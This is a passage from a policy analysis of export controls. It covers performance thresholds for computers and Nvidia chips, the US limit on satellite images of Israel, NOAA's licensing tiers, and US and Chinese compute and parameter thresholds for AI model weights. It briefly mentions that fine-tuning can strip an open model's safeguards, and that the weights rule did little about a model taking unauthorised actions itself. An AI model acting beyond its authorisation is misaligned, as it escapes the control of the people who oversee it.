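By 2000 both industry and government thought MTOPS was a poor measure. It counted calculations but did not account for how quickly a machine could fetch data from memory or pass it between processors, which often determines how fast a real job runs. Two machines with equal scores could therefore differ greatly in usefulness. Training compute has a similar weakness as a measure of AI models. MTOPS also did not distinguish specialised supercomputers from racks of ordinary servers, and the Defense Department expected small, mass-produced servers to pass 190,000 MTOPS soon.

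On 24 April 2006 the Commerce Department switched to "adjusted peak performance" (BIS, *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance*, 2006). The new score counts only calculations on numbers of at least 64 bits and multiplies them by a weight. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and were typical of specialised supercomputers, and 0.3 for other processors. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, so a vector machine reached it at about 0.83 trillion operations a second and an ordinary one at 2.5 trillion. The weights allowed the government to be stricter with rare machines than with common ones of the same raw speed.

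The new formula did not fix the way officials chose the limit. In *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), GAO reported that agencies could not document how they had arrived at 0.75. They had relied on a public ranking of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, whose entries came from the computers' owners and makers, and once again nobody had assessed all the military uses. Of 29 computers that had needed licences with extensive conditions since 2002, 28 could now go to countries such as China without a licence.

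The Defense Department replied that a full assessment was impractical because there were too many military uses and computers changed too fast. It had instead examined 94 systems that the US government used for military and nuclear research. It added that many of the computers exported since 2002 were becoming obsolete. GAO answered that a machine the US military no longer wants may still be useful to another country. The department was probably right that nobody could list every use, but Goodman and colleagues needed a much shorter list, containing only the least demanding uses above the lower bound.

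### AI chips and the gaming exemption

In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports to China of chips for training and running AI models. The rule again used a speed score, which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second condition separated data-centre chips from graphics cards for video games, because training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly share results, while a game usually needs only one.

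Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip, could do 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gave it a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992. With that score and a data exchange rate of exactly 600 gigabytes a second, it needed a licence. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but needed no licence because it exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second.

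The RTX 4090, a $1,599 gaming card, went on sale five days after the government announced the rule. It could do about 330 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gave it a score of 5,285, higher than the A100's. But its connection to other chips was slow, so Nvidia could sell it freely in China.

A year later BIS dropped connection speed from the test, closing the gap that had kept the A800 outside the controls. Any chip scoring 4,800 or more was now controlled, and data-centre chips with lower scores could be too, depending on their performance per square millimetre. To spare gamers, BIS exempted chips below 4,800 that were not designed or marketed for data centres. The RTX 4090, a gaming card, scored about 10% above that limit. Sellers could ship gaming cards that scored this high to China by giving BIS 25 days' notice, unless BIS responded by asking for a licence.

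Nvidia responded with the RTX 4090 D, which it launched in China that December. The chip had 114 of the original's 128 active processor blocks, which gave it a score of 5,285 × 114/128, or about 4,707, 2% below the limit. For the next generation, Nvidia kept the same number of blocks but slowed the AI calculations. The RTX 5090 scores about 6,700 and the Chinese version, the 5090 D, about 4,750.

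| Nvidia chip | Type | Score | Licensing for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Data centre | 4,992 | Licence from October 2022 |
| A800 | Data centre | 4,992 | Free until October 2023 |
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | 5,285 | Free until the 2023 rule, then notice or licence |
| RTX 4090 D | Gaming | 4,707 | Free under the 2023 rule |
| H20 | Data centre | 2,368 | Free until April 2025 |

The score used for chips had the same problem with the H20 as MTOPS had with computers. The H20 scored just under 2,400, one of the lower limits for data-centre chips, but it could read its memory faster than Nvidia's much more powerful H100. Memory speed matters a great deal when a company runs a finished model for its users. The H20 was therefore weak for training but strong for running models, a strength that a score based on calculations did not measure. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed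 a licence to sell the chip to China.

The gaming exemption depends on what the maker intended the chip for, whereas the encryption exemptions depended on how widely a program was sold. A gaming card above the performance limit of 4,800 stays controlled however many shops stock it. Buyers can ignore the maker's intention, as Chinese workshops did when they rebuilt RTX 4090s as compact cards for AI servers. The limit makes this less rewarding, but people can still buy many slower cards.

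BIS also kept the 4,800 limit unchanged as gaming cards exceeded it, whereas the MTOPS limit rose five times between 1999 and 2002. A fixed limit is easier to defend for AI chips because few companies can make them. Huawei's Ascend 910C, a Chinese data-centre chip, scores well above 4,800, but in June 2025 a senior US export official estimated that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. On that estimate, China had a substitute of roughly comparable speed but not enough units to meet the quantity condition in the formal foreign-availability test.

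In January 2026 BIS nevertheless eased its policy on chip sales to China. It had presumed that it would refuse these sales, but it would now consider them case by case if the chip scored below 21,000 and its memory was below a set speed. The change covered Nvidia's H200, which scores about 15,800. Supporters of the change argued that Huawei would take the Chinese market if American companies stayed out.

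## Satellite image limits set by what others sell

American officials could raise the limit on computer exports without a finding of foreign availability. Satellite images of Israel are a clearer example, because the law defines the limit by what other companies sell. Under the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, which Congress passed in September 1996, American satellite companies' images of Israel may be "no more detailed or precise" than images already "available from commercial sources". Officials have taken "commercial sources" to mean foreign ones.

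The amendment was a response to old spy photographs. President Clinton declassified more than 860,000 of them in 1995. On 25 June 1996 Israel's most-read newspaper printed a declassified photograph of the country's Dimona nuclear reactor on its front page, and Jon Kyl introduced the amendment in the Senate the next day. The United States has no such limit on images of its own territory, as the imagery analyst Matt Korda pointed out in a report carried by Michigan Public (2023).

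### Metres per pixel

The usual measure of an image's detail is ground sample distance, the width of ground that one pixel covers. At 2 metres a pixel covers 4 square metres, and at 0.4 metres it covers 0.16, so the same area gets 25 times as many pixels. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide fills about two pixels at 2 metres and about 50 at 0.4 metres.

Sellers can also sharpen an image after the satellite takes it. South Korea's Kompsat-3A records black-and-white images at about 0.55 metres, and its operator sharpens them to 0.4 metres. The limit for Israel covers both raw and processed images.

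### Eight years behind the market

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the weather and ocean agency that also licenses private imaging satellites, first thought a 1-metre resolution limit would be acceptable. Officials considered Russia's 2-metre film photographs about as good as 1-metre digital images. In July 1998 the State and Commerce Departments decided that 1-metre images were not reliably available, and the limit became 2 metres. In 2006 NOAA promised to check the foreign market at least once a year and publish what it found.

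Two Oxford archaeologists, Zerbini and Fradley, later looked for those reviews. In *Higher resolution satellite imagery of Israel and Palestine*, they report finding only a brief mention of one, from 2007, which had changed nothing. Meanwhile, foreign companies had begun selling more detailed images than the limit allowed.

| Date | Sharpest foreign images of Israel on sale | US limit |
|---|---|---|
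| July 1998 | About 2 m (Russia) | 2 m |
| 2012 | 0.5 m (France) | 2 m |
| 2015 | 0.4 m (South Korea) | 2 m |
| October 2018 | 0.4 m | 2 m, kept after a review |
| July 2020 | 0.4 m | 0.4 m |

The French images came from Pléiades, a pair of satellites operated by Airbus, and eventually covered all of Israel and the Palestinian territories. The Korean images, from Kompsat-3A, were sharper, but when the archaeologists checked, that satellite's archive covered about 6% of Israel and 16% of the Palestinian territories.

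Zerbini and Fradley wanted to monitor damage to ancient sites, but at 2-metre resolution they could see new buildings and not the pits that looters dig. They argued that, under the amendment's own terms, the French sales should have triggered a change in 2012. They also tried to buy images from American resellers. One refused to sell them Pléiades images but later agreed. Another insisted that it couldn't sell Pléiades images of the area sharper than 2 metres, then offered them the even sharper Korean images.

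NOAA began a review in 2017, after two American companies gave it evidence of the foreign sales, according to i24NEWS's *Israel could soon be unblurred on Google Earth*. More than a year later, NOAA kept the limit at 2 metres in its *Notice of Findings Regarding Non-U.S. Commercial Availability of Satellite Imagery* (2018). It accepted that foreign companies were taking sharper images but had found very few for sale. Customers had to apply, and the terms of sale often stopped them from passing the images on. NOAA concluded that the images were not "readily and consistently available in sufficient quantities".

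This answer has some merit, because an image that a customer needs permission to buy and cannot republish is a poor substitute for one that anybody can open in Google Earth. But the requirement for sufficient quantities came from NOAA's own 2006 regulations, and the amendment itself requires only that the images be available. NOAA also did not report how it had carried out the review, an omission that Fradley (2020) complained about in *EAMENA leads reform on satellite imagery restrictions in the Levant*. As a result, nobody could compare NOAA's evidence with the archaeologists', which included a United Nations study that had used Pléiades images to assess war damage in Gaza in 2014.

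The limit also risked keeping itself in place. Some resellers wrongly believed that it applied to foreign images and refused to sell them. An official who asked those resellers what they sold would have concluded that sharp images were hard to get.

In 2020 NOAA tried again and described its method. Brothers (2020), in *Kyl-Bingaman Update*, counted 12 companies in eight foreign countries whose satellites could take images sharper than 2 metres. NOAA contacted 16 operators and resellers. Five sold images of Israel that sharp, seven did not, and four gave no clear answer. The agency obtained 12 sample images and made two independent measurements of each one's resolution. On average the true resolution was within 6 centimetres of what the seller advertised. The sharpest image measured 0.4 metres, which became the new limit on 21 July 2020.

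Brothers told an advisory committee that the main change since 2018 was the growth of resellers, according to SpaceNews. Because American resellers do not need a NOAA licence, one could legally sell a sharp French image of Tel Aviv while an American satellite company had to blur its own.

The delay was eight years counting from the first French sales, about three counting from when American companies reported them, and less than two if NOAA was right in 2018. Eight years is probably the fairest figure for buyers who could pay, since Airbus had been selling to them all along. People who relied on free maps had a weaker case that a substitute existed.

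Those are also the people from whom the old limit could still have kept sharper images. Israel Hayom's *High-res satellite images could help Hezbollah, Hamas target Israel* (2020) reported that an Israeli defence official warned of a possible security risk when the limit changed. By then, an armed group with money and a willing middleman had probably been able to buy sharper images for years, but one that used only free maps would mostly have seen blurred ones. Even this benefit is doubtful, because Israel itself offers free high-resolution images of the territory it controls, according to Al-Shabaka's *The US Law Restricting Satellite Imagery of Palestine-Israel*, a commentary from a Palestinian policy network.

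A second delay may already have started. In its *Notice of Findings Regarding Commercial Availability of Non-U.S. Satellite Imagery* (2020), NOAA promised routine reviews and invited the public to send evidence of anything sharper than 0.4 metres. Airbus's next satellites, which take 0.3-metre images, entered service in late 2021, and NOAA does not seem to have issued a new finding for Israel since. But 0.3-metre images of Israel in particular may still be hard to buy.

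### Three tiers for every imaging satellite

In the same year NOAA began basing its rules for all the private imaging satellites it licenses on whether similar images were already available elsewhere. The older rules had attached permanent conditions to licences, such as limits on resolution, which worked reasonably well while most of the world's commercial satellites were American. In 2006 there were 25 US licences and roughly 29 foreign systems. By 2020 foreign companies and governments had launched or planned more than 250 others.

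NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), the document that explains the new rule, gives the example of radar satellites, which can take images at night and through cloud. American companies could not sell radar images sharper than 0.5 metres, while foreign competitors were selling them at 0.24 metres. Loosening the American limit to match each new foreign product would still have left American companies "no better than tied for first place".

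In 2019, NOAA proposed sorting satellites by the risk they posed to national security. Companies objected that almost every commercial system would count as high-risk. The final rule sorts them by whether anyone else offers "substantially the same" data, meaning data that a buyer would accept as a substitute. The licence counts in this table are from NOAA's *Remote Sensing License Tiering Q2 2023* (2023).

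| Tier | Who already offers the same data | Conditions beyond the basic ones | Licences in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sources without a US licence, usually foreign | None | 74 |
| 2 | Only companies with a US licence | Shutter control, limits on photographing other satellites | 1 |
| 3 | Nobody | The Tier 2 conditions, plus temporary ones written for that system | 22 |

Shutter control lets the government order a company to temporarily stop taking or distributing certain images, for instance during a military operation. Tier 1 companies are exempt because foreign satellites would keep taking the same pictures. Tier 2 and 3 companies also need the owner's consent before taking a detailed picture of another satellite, and must give the government five days' notice. The limit for Israel is one of the basic conditions, which apply to all three tiers.

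The Commerce Department, acting through NOAA, has seven days after an application is complete to decide how new the system's capabilities are and assign a tier. It consults the Defense and State Departments, and either can ask it to reconsider and then appeal. For a Tier 3 system, those two departments have 21 days to propose temporary conditions. Commerce aims to write the least restrictive conditions that would work, but the eCFR's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) requires it to accept the other departments' judgement of the risk, which in practice is largely the Defense Department's.

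When a foreign rival starts selling equivalent data, Commerce can move the American system to Tier 1. It notifies the company in writing, and the extra conditions end at once. Commerce can only move a system to lighter conditions, unless the company asks to change its own satellite. If the foreign rival later went out of business, the rule would not let Commerce restore the old conditions.

### The conditions that expired in 2023

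Temporary conditions also expire automatically. Each lasts at most a year from when the government first gets data good enough to judge the system, and Commerce can extend it twice, by up to a year each time. After three years, only a personal request from the Secretary of Defense or State can extend it further. NOAA reasoned that foreign companies would eventually copy any new capability, so the government should use the time to learn how to protect itself.

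The first set reached the three-year mark on 19 July 2023. NOAA removed 39 temporary conditions, including all those on X-band radar, a common type of imaging radar, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *NOAA Eliminates Restrictive Operating Conditions From Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Licenses* (2023). For some other kinds of imaging, the restrictions shrank to less than 1% of the Earth's surface. The Secretary of Defense asked to keep a small number of conditions and has to justify them again every year.

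These conditions expired at the deadline, without NOAA having to find a foreign rival first. This partly solves the problem of American companies only being allowed to match their rivals, since a company must ordinarily wait at most three years before it can sell something nobody else has. The limit for Israel has no such deadline. That October, as war began in Gaza, an executive at the radar company Umbra told Payload, a space news site, that Israel was the only place where a resolution limit still applied.

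### Comparing products and checking often

The tier system puts its strictest conditions on the newest capabilities. A company needs a licence before it operates a satellite, so the government can set conditions before anyone buys the first image. The company cannot avoid them by citing a less capable competitor. A similar AI rule would exempt models whose capabilities are already available elsewhere and put a time limit on the heaviest duties.

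But the tiers measure novelty, which is only loosely related to danger. A harmless new sensor starts in Tier 3, although the Defense Department need not ask for special conditions. A dangerous sensor that a foreign company already matches goes straight to Tier 1. NOAA accepted this because restricting only American companies would not have prevented the harm.

The system also needs products that officials can compare. Optical images are easy to compare, because an analyst can measure a sample's resolution without knowing which satellite took it. Radar systems are harder to compare. NOAA looks at how much information they collect per square metre and treats two as equivalent if they are within 25% of each other. AI models would be harder still, because each has thousands of abilities and a tester can miss one by asking in the wrong way.

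Officials can also only compare images that are on sale. India's Cartosat-3 satellite takes images at 0.25 metres, but NOAA did not count it as a benchmark because access to its data was "very constrained". This approach makes sense if the aim is to avoid punishing American sellers, but it would be a bad way to find out what other governments can see.

Finally, limits based on what others sell require someone to keep checking the market. NOAA undertakes to update its tier thresholds at least quarterly, and companies can send in evidence about their rivals, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Tier Categorization*. Companies have a good reason to do so, which makes the work easier. The checking can also be quick, since the archaeologists did most of their research on Israel in two weeks. But the licensing office had just four staff in late 2023, as Payload's *The Future of CRSRA With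 Its New Director* reported, and NOAA has let such a schedule slip before, with the annual reviews it promised in 2006.

Outsiders can only partly check where NOAA draws the lines between tiers. NOAA publicly lists the best foreign systems, which mark the edge of Tier 1, but in 2023 it stopped listing the best American ones, which help show where Tier 3 begins. A bill in Congress, H.R. 1325, would require NOAA to report publicly why it puts systems in each tier, according to SatNews (2026).

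## Export rules for model weights in the United States and China

American satellite companies face lighter conditions once a foreign rival offers equivalent data. In January 2025 the US government put a similar exemption into a new export control on AI model weights, category 4E091. The control was part of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which also limited chip exports. Two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, so there is no record of how it worked in practice. Its text still shows in detail how a government might tie a control on AI models to what is already public. In October 2026 China proposed controls that use the same number of training operations as the US rule.

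### What category 4E091 covered

The category covered the weights of AI models trained with 10^26 or more operations. The rule's technical notes explain how to count these operations. For a simple network, processing one piece of training data takes two operations per weight, and working out how to adjust the weights takes another four. Training a model with N weights on D pieces of data therefore takes about 6 × N × D operations.

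Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models of its time, has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Training it took about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion operations, or 3.8 × 10^25, a little over a third of the threshold.

Companies had to count fine-tuning and other later training as well as the main training run, and sometimes another model's training too. For example, a lab might have trained a secret model with 3 × 10^26 operations, then trained a small model on its answers, using only 10^25. If more than 10% of the small model's training used those unpublished answers, the lab had to add the secret model's operations to the small model's total, which put the small model over the threshold. Without this provision, a lab could have passed much of a controlled model's ability to an uncontrolled one.

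A company needed a licence to send controlled weights to any other country. BIS would normally approve exports to 18 close partners, such as Japan and the United Kingdom, and refuse the rest. Companies based in the United States or those 18 places could store weights in most other countries without a licence if the building and its computers were secure enough. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI laws, includes the security conditions. For example, companies had to keep the weights on machines that no other organisation used and limit how fast data could leave through any connection to them.

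The rule applied only when weights crossed a border, whether or not the company had released the model. It could therefore cover the most advanced models inside labs. But a lab could use an unreleased model on American servers indefinitely without a licence. It could also sell foreigners access to the model through a programming interface, because the weights would not move. The rule protected weights from theft and resale but did little about misuse by paying customers or unauthorised actions by the model itself.

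### Published weights and models built on them

Category 4E091 did not cover published weights, whatever the model could do. BIS used the ordinary export-law definition of "published".

BIS also exempted models built by training an open-weight model further, unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the operations used in the original training, whichever was higher. (The rule's introduction gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, but the control itself uses 2.5 × 10^25.) The percentage sets the limit only when the original model was trained with more than 10^26 operations.

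A company could train an open-weight model that had used 2 × 10^26 operations with up to 5 × 10^25 more, keep the result secret and export it freely. For a model originally trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, the allowance was 2.5 × 10^25, so the result could exceed 10^26 in total and still be exempt. For a model originally trained with 4 × 10^25, the allowance made no difference, because using all of it would bring the total to only 6.5 × 10^25, too few operations for the category to apply.

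This test measures how much training a company adds, regardless of its purpose. Removing a model's safeguards or teaching it more about viruses usually takes a tiny fraction of the original training, so the exemption covered nearly all the changes that could make an open-weight model more dangerous. BIS wanted to protect the many small firms that adapt open-weight models for ordinary uses, but regulators can't distinguish those firms' changes from dangerous ones by counting operations.

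### How an open release could free a closed model

A second exemption covered closed models trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the most advanced published model. BIS officials would judge the published model's ability by combining results from widely used benchmarks, then estimate how many operations a developer would need to reach that ability using the most efficient published methods.

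In effect, the control began at 10^26 operations or at this estimate, whichever was higher. An imaginary American company with two closed models shows how the exemption could work overnight:

1. On Monday, officials estimate that matching the best open-weight model would take 8 × 10^25 operations. The control begins at 10^26. The company's models, trained with 2 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26 operations, both need licences.
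2. On Tuesday, a Chinese developer publishes the weights of a much better model. Matching it would take 3 × 10^26 operations, so the control now begins there.
3. The company's smaller model no longer needs a licence under 4E091. The larger one still does.

The company has done nothing, and its smaller model is as capable as it was on Monday. But to rely on the change, the company would need an official estimate or a classification from BIS, and the rule set no deadline for updating the estimate.

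BIS justified the exemption by arguing that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a more powerful one was free to download. But the exemption compared models by training operations, and BIS itself noted that closed developers had secret methods that got more ability out of the same computing power. The smaller model in the example might therefore be better than the Chinese one, and worth stealing, yet still lose its protection. A developer that used computing power inefficiently could need a licence for a model worse than the free one.

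The benchmarks were also general, so an open-weight model with better average results would exempt from the controls a closed model that was mediocre at most tasks but exceptional at finding software flaws. The formal foreign-availability test requires comparable quality for the item in question, which an average over many unrelated abilities measures only loosely. The test's quantity condition is much easier to meet for weights than for chips, because one upload can supply the whole world.

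To give companies certainty, BIS provided that better training methods should not lower the number of operations once officials had set it, so the exemption could only grow. This makes sense for the published model, since its weights remain public, but an estimate that mistakenly favoured exporters would be hard to correct without changing the rule.

### The government's reasons and the objections

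BIS thought weights needed stricter control than other parts of a model because training them takes thousands of advanced chips, but a thief could copy a finished set and send it anywhere in seconds. One theft could permanently give a terrorist group all of the model's capabilities, and the group could then remove the model's safeguards.

BIS also chose 10^26 operations to put the threshold just above the models already available. It had found concerning abilities in smaller models, but companies already stored those models all over the world and foreign developers offered similar ones, so it judged that controls on them would be ineffective. Government experts expected the next generation, at around 10^26 operations, to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

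BIS gave three reasons for not restricting open-weight models. It knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations, it judged the best of them less powerful than the best closed models, and it valued their uses, such as independent safety research and translation tools by small companies. It concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks "for now" and said the government would keep watching.

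Critics called the exemption for open models a loophole. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compared the policy to restricting access to a factory "while the blueprints are posted online". This objection was weak in January 2025 if BIS was right that closed models were ahead of open ones. In that case, the controls still protected the capabilities that open models lacked, since the exemption only covered what people already had.

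The objection became stronger as the gap narrowed. AKE Group's *China* (2026), a risk briefing, reported on Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Independent evaluators placed it third among all model families on several composite benchmarks in July 2026, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If a rule like 4E091 had compared models by benchmark results, K3's release would have exempted every closed model on the market outside those two families. The rule would still have mattered for any unreleased models better than anything on sale.

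Most of the public opposition was to the rule's limits on how many AI chips companies could sell to most countries. BIS abandoned the whole rule on 13 May 2025, arguing that it would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. These reasons had little to do with whether 4E091 set its threshold in the right place. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, said it would publish a formal notice of rescission and promised a replacement.

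No general replacement for the weights control had appeared by August 2026. In June, however, the Commerce Department had required licences for particular Anthropic models by letter, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. In August, Cheung and Wang's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026) concluded that Washington had no legal tool for controlling weights, which seems right for published weights but is too strong for closed models.

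### Models that became better without more training

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained below the threshold of 10^26 operations. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

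If BIS had enforced 4E091 unchanged, Anthropic could probably have exported the weights of many of these models without a licence under that category. Some might still have counted as over the threshold because of the provision on training data generated by larger models. BIS had set the threshold to capture the generation after the models of early 2025, but much of that generation fell below it.

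Better training methods explain why. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines benchmark results with training-compute data in its *Capabilities Index* to estimate how much of the improvement comes from better software. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) put the gain from better algorithms at about sixfold a year. At that rate, the gain over the 23 months between the rule and Kaplan's post is about 31-fold, so a developer could match a 10^26-operation model from January 2025 with roughly 3 × 10^24 operations. The true rate is uncertain and differs between tasks, but even at threefold a year the developer would need only about 1.2 × 10^25.

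The limit on computer exports became stricter over time because faster machines kept reaching it. A fixed limit on training compute instead becomes looser, because training a model of a given ability takes less compute each year. BIS would have had to lower the threshold repeatedly to keep covering the same abilities.

Lowering the threshold to 3 × 10^24 operations would also have caused problems. It would have covered a large number of closed models, many no better than free ones, and BIS had already argued that controls on such models achieve nothing. Goodman and colleagues described the same dilemma for computers in 1995.

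Training compute still has a big advantage over most other measures because developers know before training whether a model will cross the threshold. As BIS pointed out, they set a compute budget before they begin. Nobody has to wait for a release or design a test that brings out everything the model can do. However, the number is hard to check from outside, as the wrong estimates for Claude show, so a government would need the developer's own records.

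Kaplan's figures show that a threshold of 10^26 operations was too high to cover the most advanced models reliably, but they don't rule out using compute as a measure. Some of the year's Claude models used more than 10^26 operations, and Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A compute threshold could be a reasonable first filter if officials lowered it regularly and added tests for models just below it. BIS said it would consider better measures as they became available.

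### China's draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, a draft revision of the country's list of technologies that companies may not export (prohibited) or may export only with permission (restricted). The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run newspaper Global Times, reports 14 additions to the prohibited list and 26 to the restricted list. The prohibited list would include the core technology of large models trained on important and sensitive state data, and of AI agents used for national defence.

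For other large models, the draft would apply if a model meets any one of three tests:

- its developer trained it with at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it is in the global top ten, by rankings or by usage, at the time of export.

China's draft controls exclude technology that is already public and do not count access over the internet as an export. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) describes this as a distinction between transferring a technology and letting people use it. The US AI Diffusion Rule made almost the same distinction.

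The stated purposes differ, though. BIS wrote mainly about weapons, cyberattacks and surveillance. In the state-run China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026), Chinese officials and experts said the changes would safeguard national security and protect core technologies. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reported that the revision was routine and not directed at any country. A top-ten test suits a government that wants to keep its best technology at home, but it is a poor measure of danger because it ranks models against each other, regardless of whether any of them could help build a weapon.

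The parameter test covers different models from the compute test. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network, so most of the parameters add little to the compute needed for training. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from 2025, had a trillion parameters but used about 32 billion for each token. It was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took roughly 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or about 3 × 10^24, operations. Llama 3.1 405B had fewer than half as many parameters but used nearly 13 times as much training compute.

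Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would meet the parameter test, and its third place among model families in July 2026 would have met the ranking test too. DeepSeek V4, another prominent Chinese model, was released in April 2026. Its largest version has 1.6 trillion parameters (China AI News Digest, 2026), so the draft would cover it only if it met the training compute or ranking test.

The ranking test also depends on which ranking officials use. Kimi K3 was third on composite benchmarks but first on a website-building leaderboard, where developers compared models without knowing which was which. A specialised model could be in the top ten of one ranking and far down another.

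The table applies the tests to hypothetical closed models whose developer wants to send the weights abroad. It assumes that no open-weight model has yet raised the American threshold above 10^26.

| Model | 10^26 operations (US rule and Chinese draft) | 2 trillion parameters (Chinese draft) | Global top ten (Chinese draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased, 3 × 10^26 operations, 1 trillion parameters | Yes | No | No |
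| Unreleased, 5 × 10^25 operations, 3 trillion parameters | No | Yes | No |
| Unreleased, 5 × 10^25 operations, 1 trillion parameters | No | No | No |
| Same size as the row above, but sold online and fifth in the rankings | No | No | Yes |

The third model could be the most capable in the world and none of the tests would cover it. Public rankings normally include only models that outsiders can use, and public usage figures exclude a developer's internal use. The ranking test therefore works like a release trigger. It could also encourage secrecy, because a company could avoid the restrictions that begin once a model is ranked by transferring the weights of a small, efficient model to a foreign partner before release.

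The ranking test also has a moving baseline. When enough better models appear, a model drops out of the top ten and its developer may export it, unless another test applies. Ten better closed models from American companies would be enough, even if foreign buyers could not obtain any of their weights. The American exemption was stricter on this point because it required that an equivalent model be free to download.

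The draft was still a proposal on 29 October 2026, according to EconoTimes, and the ministries do not seem to have adopted it since. A separate requirement to register some technology transfers in advance took effect the day the draft came out.

### Control before publication

Export controls can do almost nothing once a developer has published a model's weights. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, explained why in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which BIS cited in its rule. The developer can't recall the weights or see what people do with them, and a hostile user can pass on a version without safeguards. A licence requirement would bind law-abiding companies, but anyone else could download a copy from another country.

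Some people in the industry think this matters less for very large models. An engineer at the Chinese company Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing its weights changes little, because few people have enough computing power to run the models at a threatening scale. Kimi K3's weights would take up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to half a byte each, enough to fill the memory of 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes apiece. Most individuals don't own that much hardware, but a company or a well-funded criminal group could rent three servers with eight chips each. The engineer's argument is therefore a better answer to concerns about mass misuse than to concerns about one determined attacker, and it weakens as smaller models become as capable as large ones.

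Governments could act before publication instead. Huang Li, a Chinese scholar whose work Cheung and Wang describe, wants to bar developers from publishing the weights of listed models, including any that could help someone work out how to make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. In May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers at a meeting held by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court. Developers would register basic open-source technology with the government, put frontier technology through a security assessment, and in principle not publish the most sensitive technology.

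Officials can have time to test a model before its weights become public. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the full weights on 27 July. During those 11 days, outsiders could use the model and officials could still have stopped the upload. They would have had more time if they had tested the model before 16 July.

It isn't clear that the October draft would allow such a step. If a first upload to a foreign website counts as an export, a developer would need permission before publishing a restricted model, because the exclusion for public technology would apply only after publication. If it doesn't count, any developer could end the control on a model by publishing it, as in the United States. China also has strong reasons to keep allowing open releases. According to Cheung and Wang, open releases let developers elsewhere improve Chinese models, which partly makes up for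 a shortage of computing power, and give Chinese chipmakers a model to optimise their products for.

In 2026, the United States moved towards testing models before release, but only closed ones. President Trump signed an executive order on 3 June that led to a framework for voluntary government reviews. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework applied to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define "state of the art". Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) added that the framework did not restrict open models after release.

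As a result, officials review models that a company could later withdraw or fix, but skip open-weight models, whose release is permanent. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reported that officials told AI companies on 4 August that they were considering adding open-weight models. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios that a voluntary framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models like Kimi K3. His point about Chinese developers is fair, but it doesn't justify leaving out American developers, who might well agree to a review.

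Requiring permission to publish weights would raise the same free-speech problem the government faced when it restricted encryption. *The Open Weight Paradox* describes the constitutional protection of code as a genuine barrier to restricting published weights. The courts never settled how far that protection goes, and the argument for protecting weights is probably weaker than the one for protecting source code. The majority in *Bernstein* relied on cryptographers' use of source code to exchange ideas. Nobody reads the trillions of numbers in a model's weights for that purpose, although researchers do study them and could argue that they need to share them.

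A national rule would also bind only some developers. If American companies needed permission to publish model weights and Chinese companies did not, people everywhere could still download the Chinese models, and vice versa.

NTIA argued that what closed models can do now is a good indicator of what open-weight models may do later. It recommended that the US government encourage, or require where it has the authority, independent audits of closed models more capable than the best open ones. An audit that found a dangerous ability would give officials and defenders time to prepare before anyone could download a model with the same ability. In July 2026, Kimi K3 was behind only two model families, so audits of models already on sale would have given little time, though audits of unreleased models could give more.

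## The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

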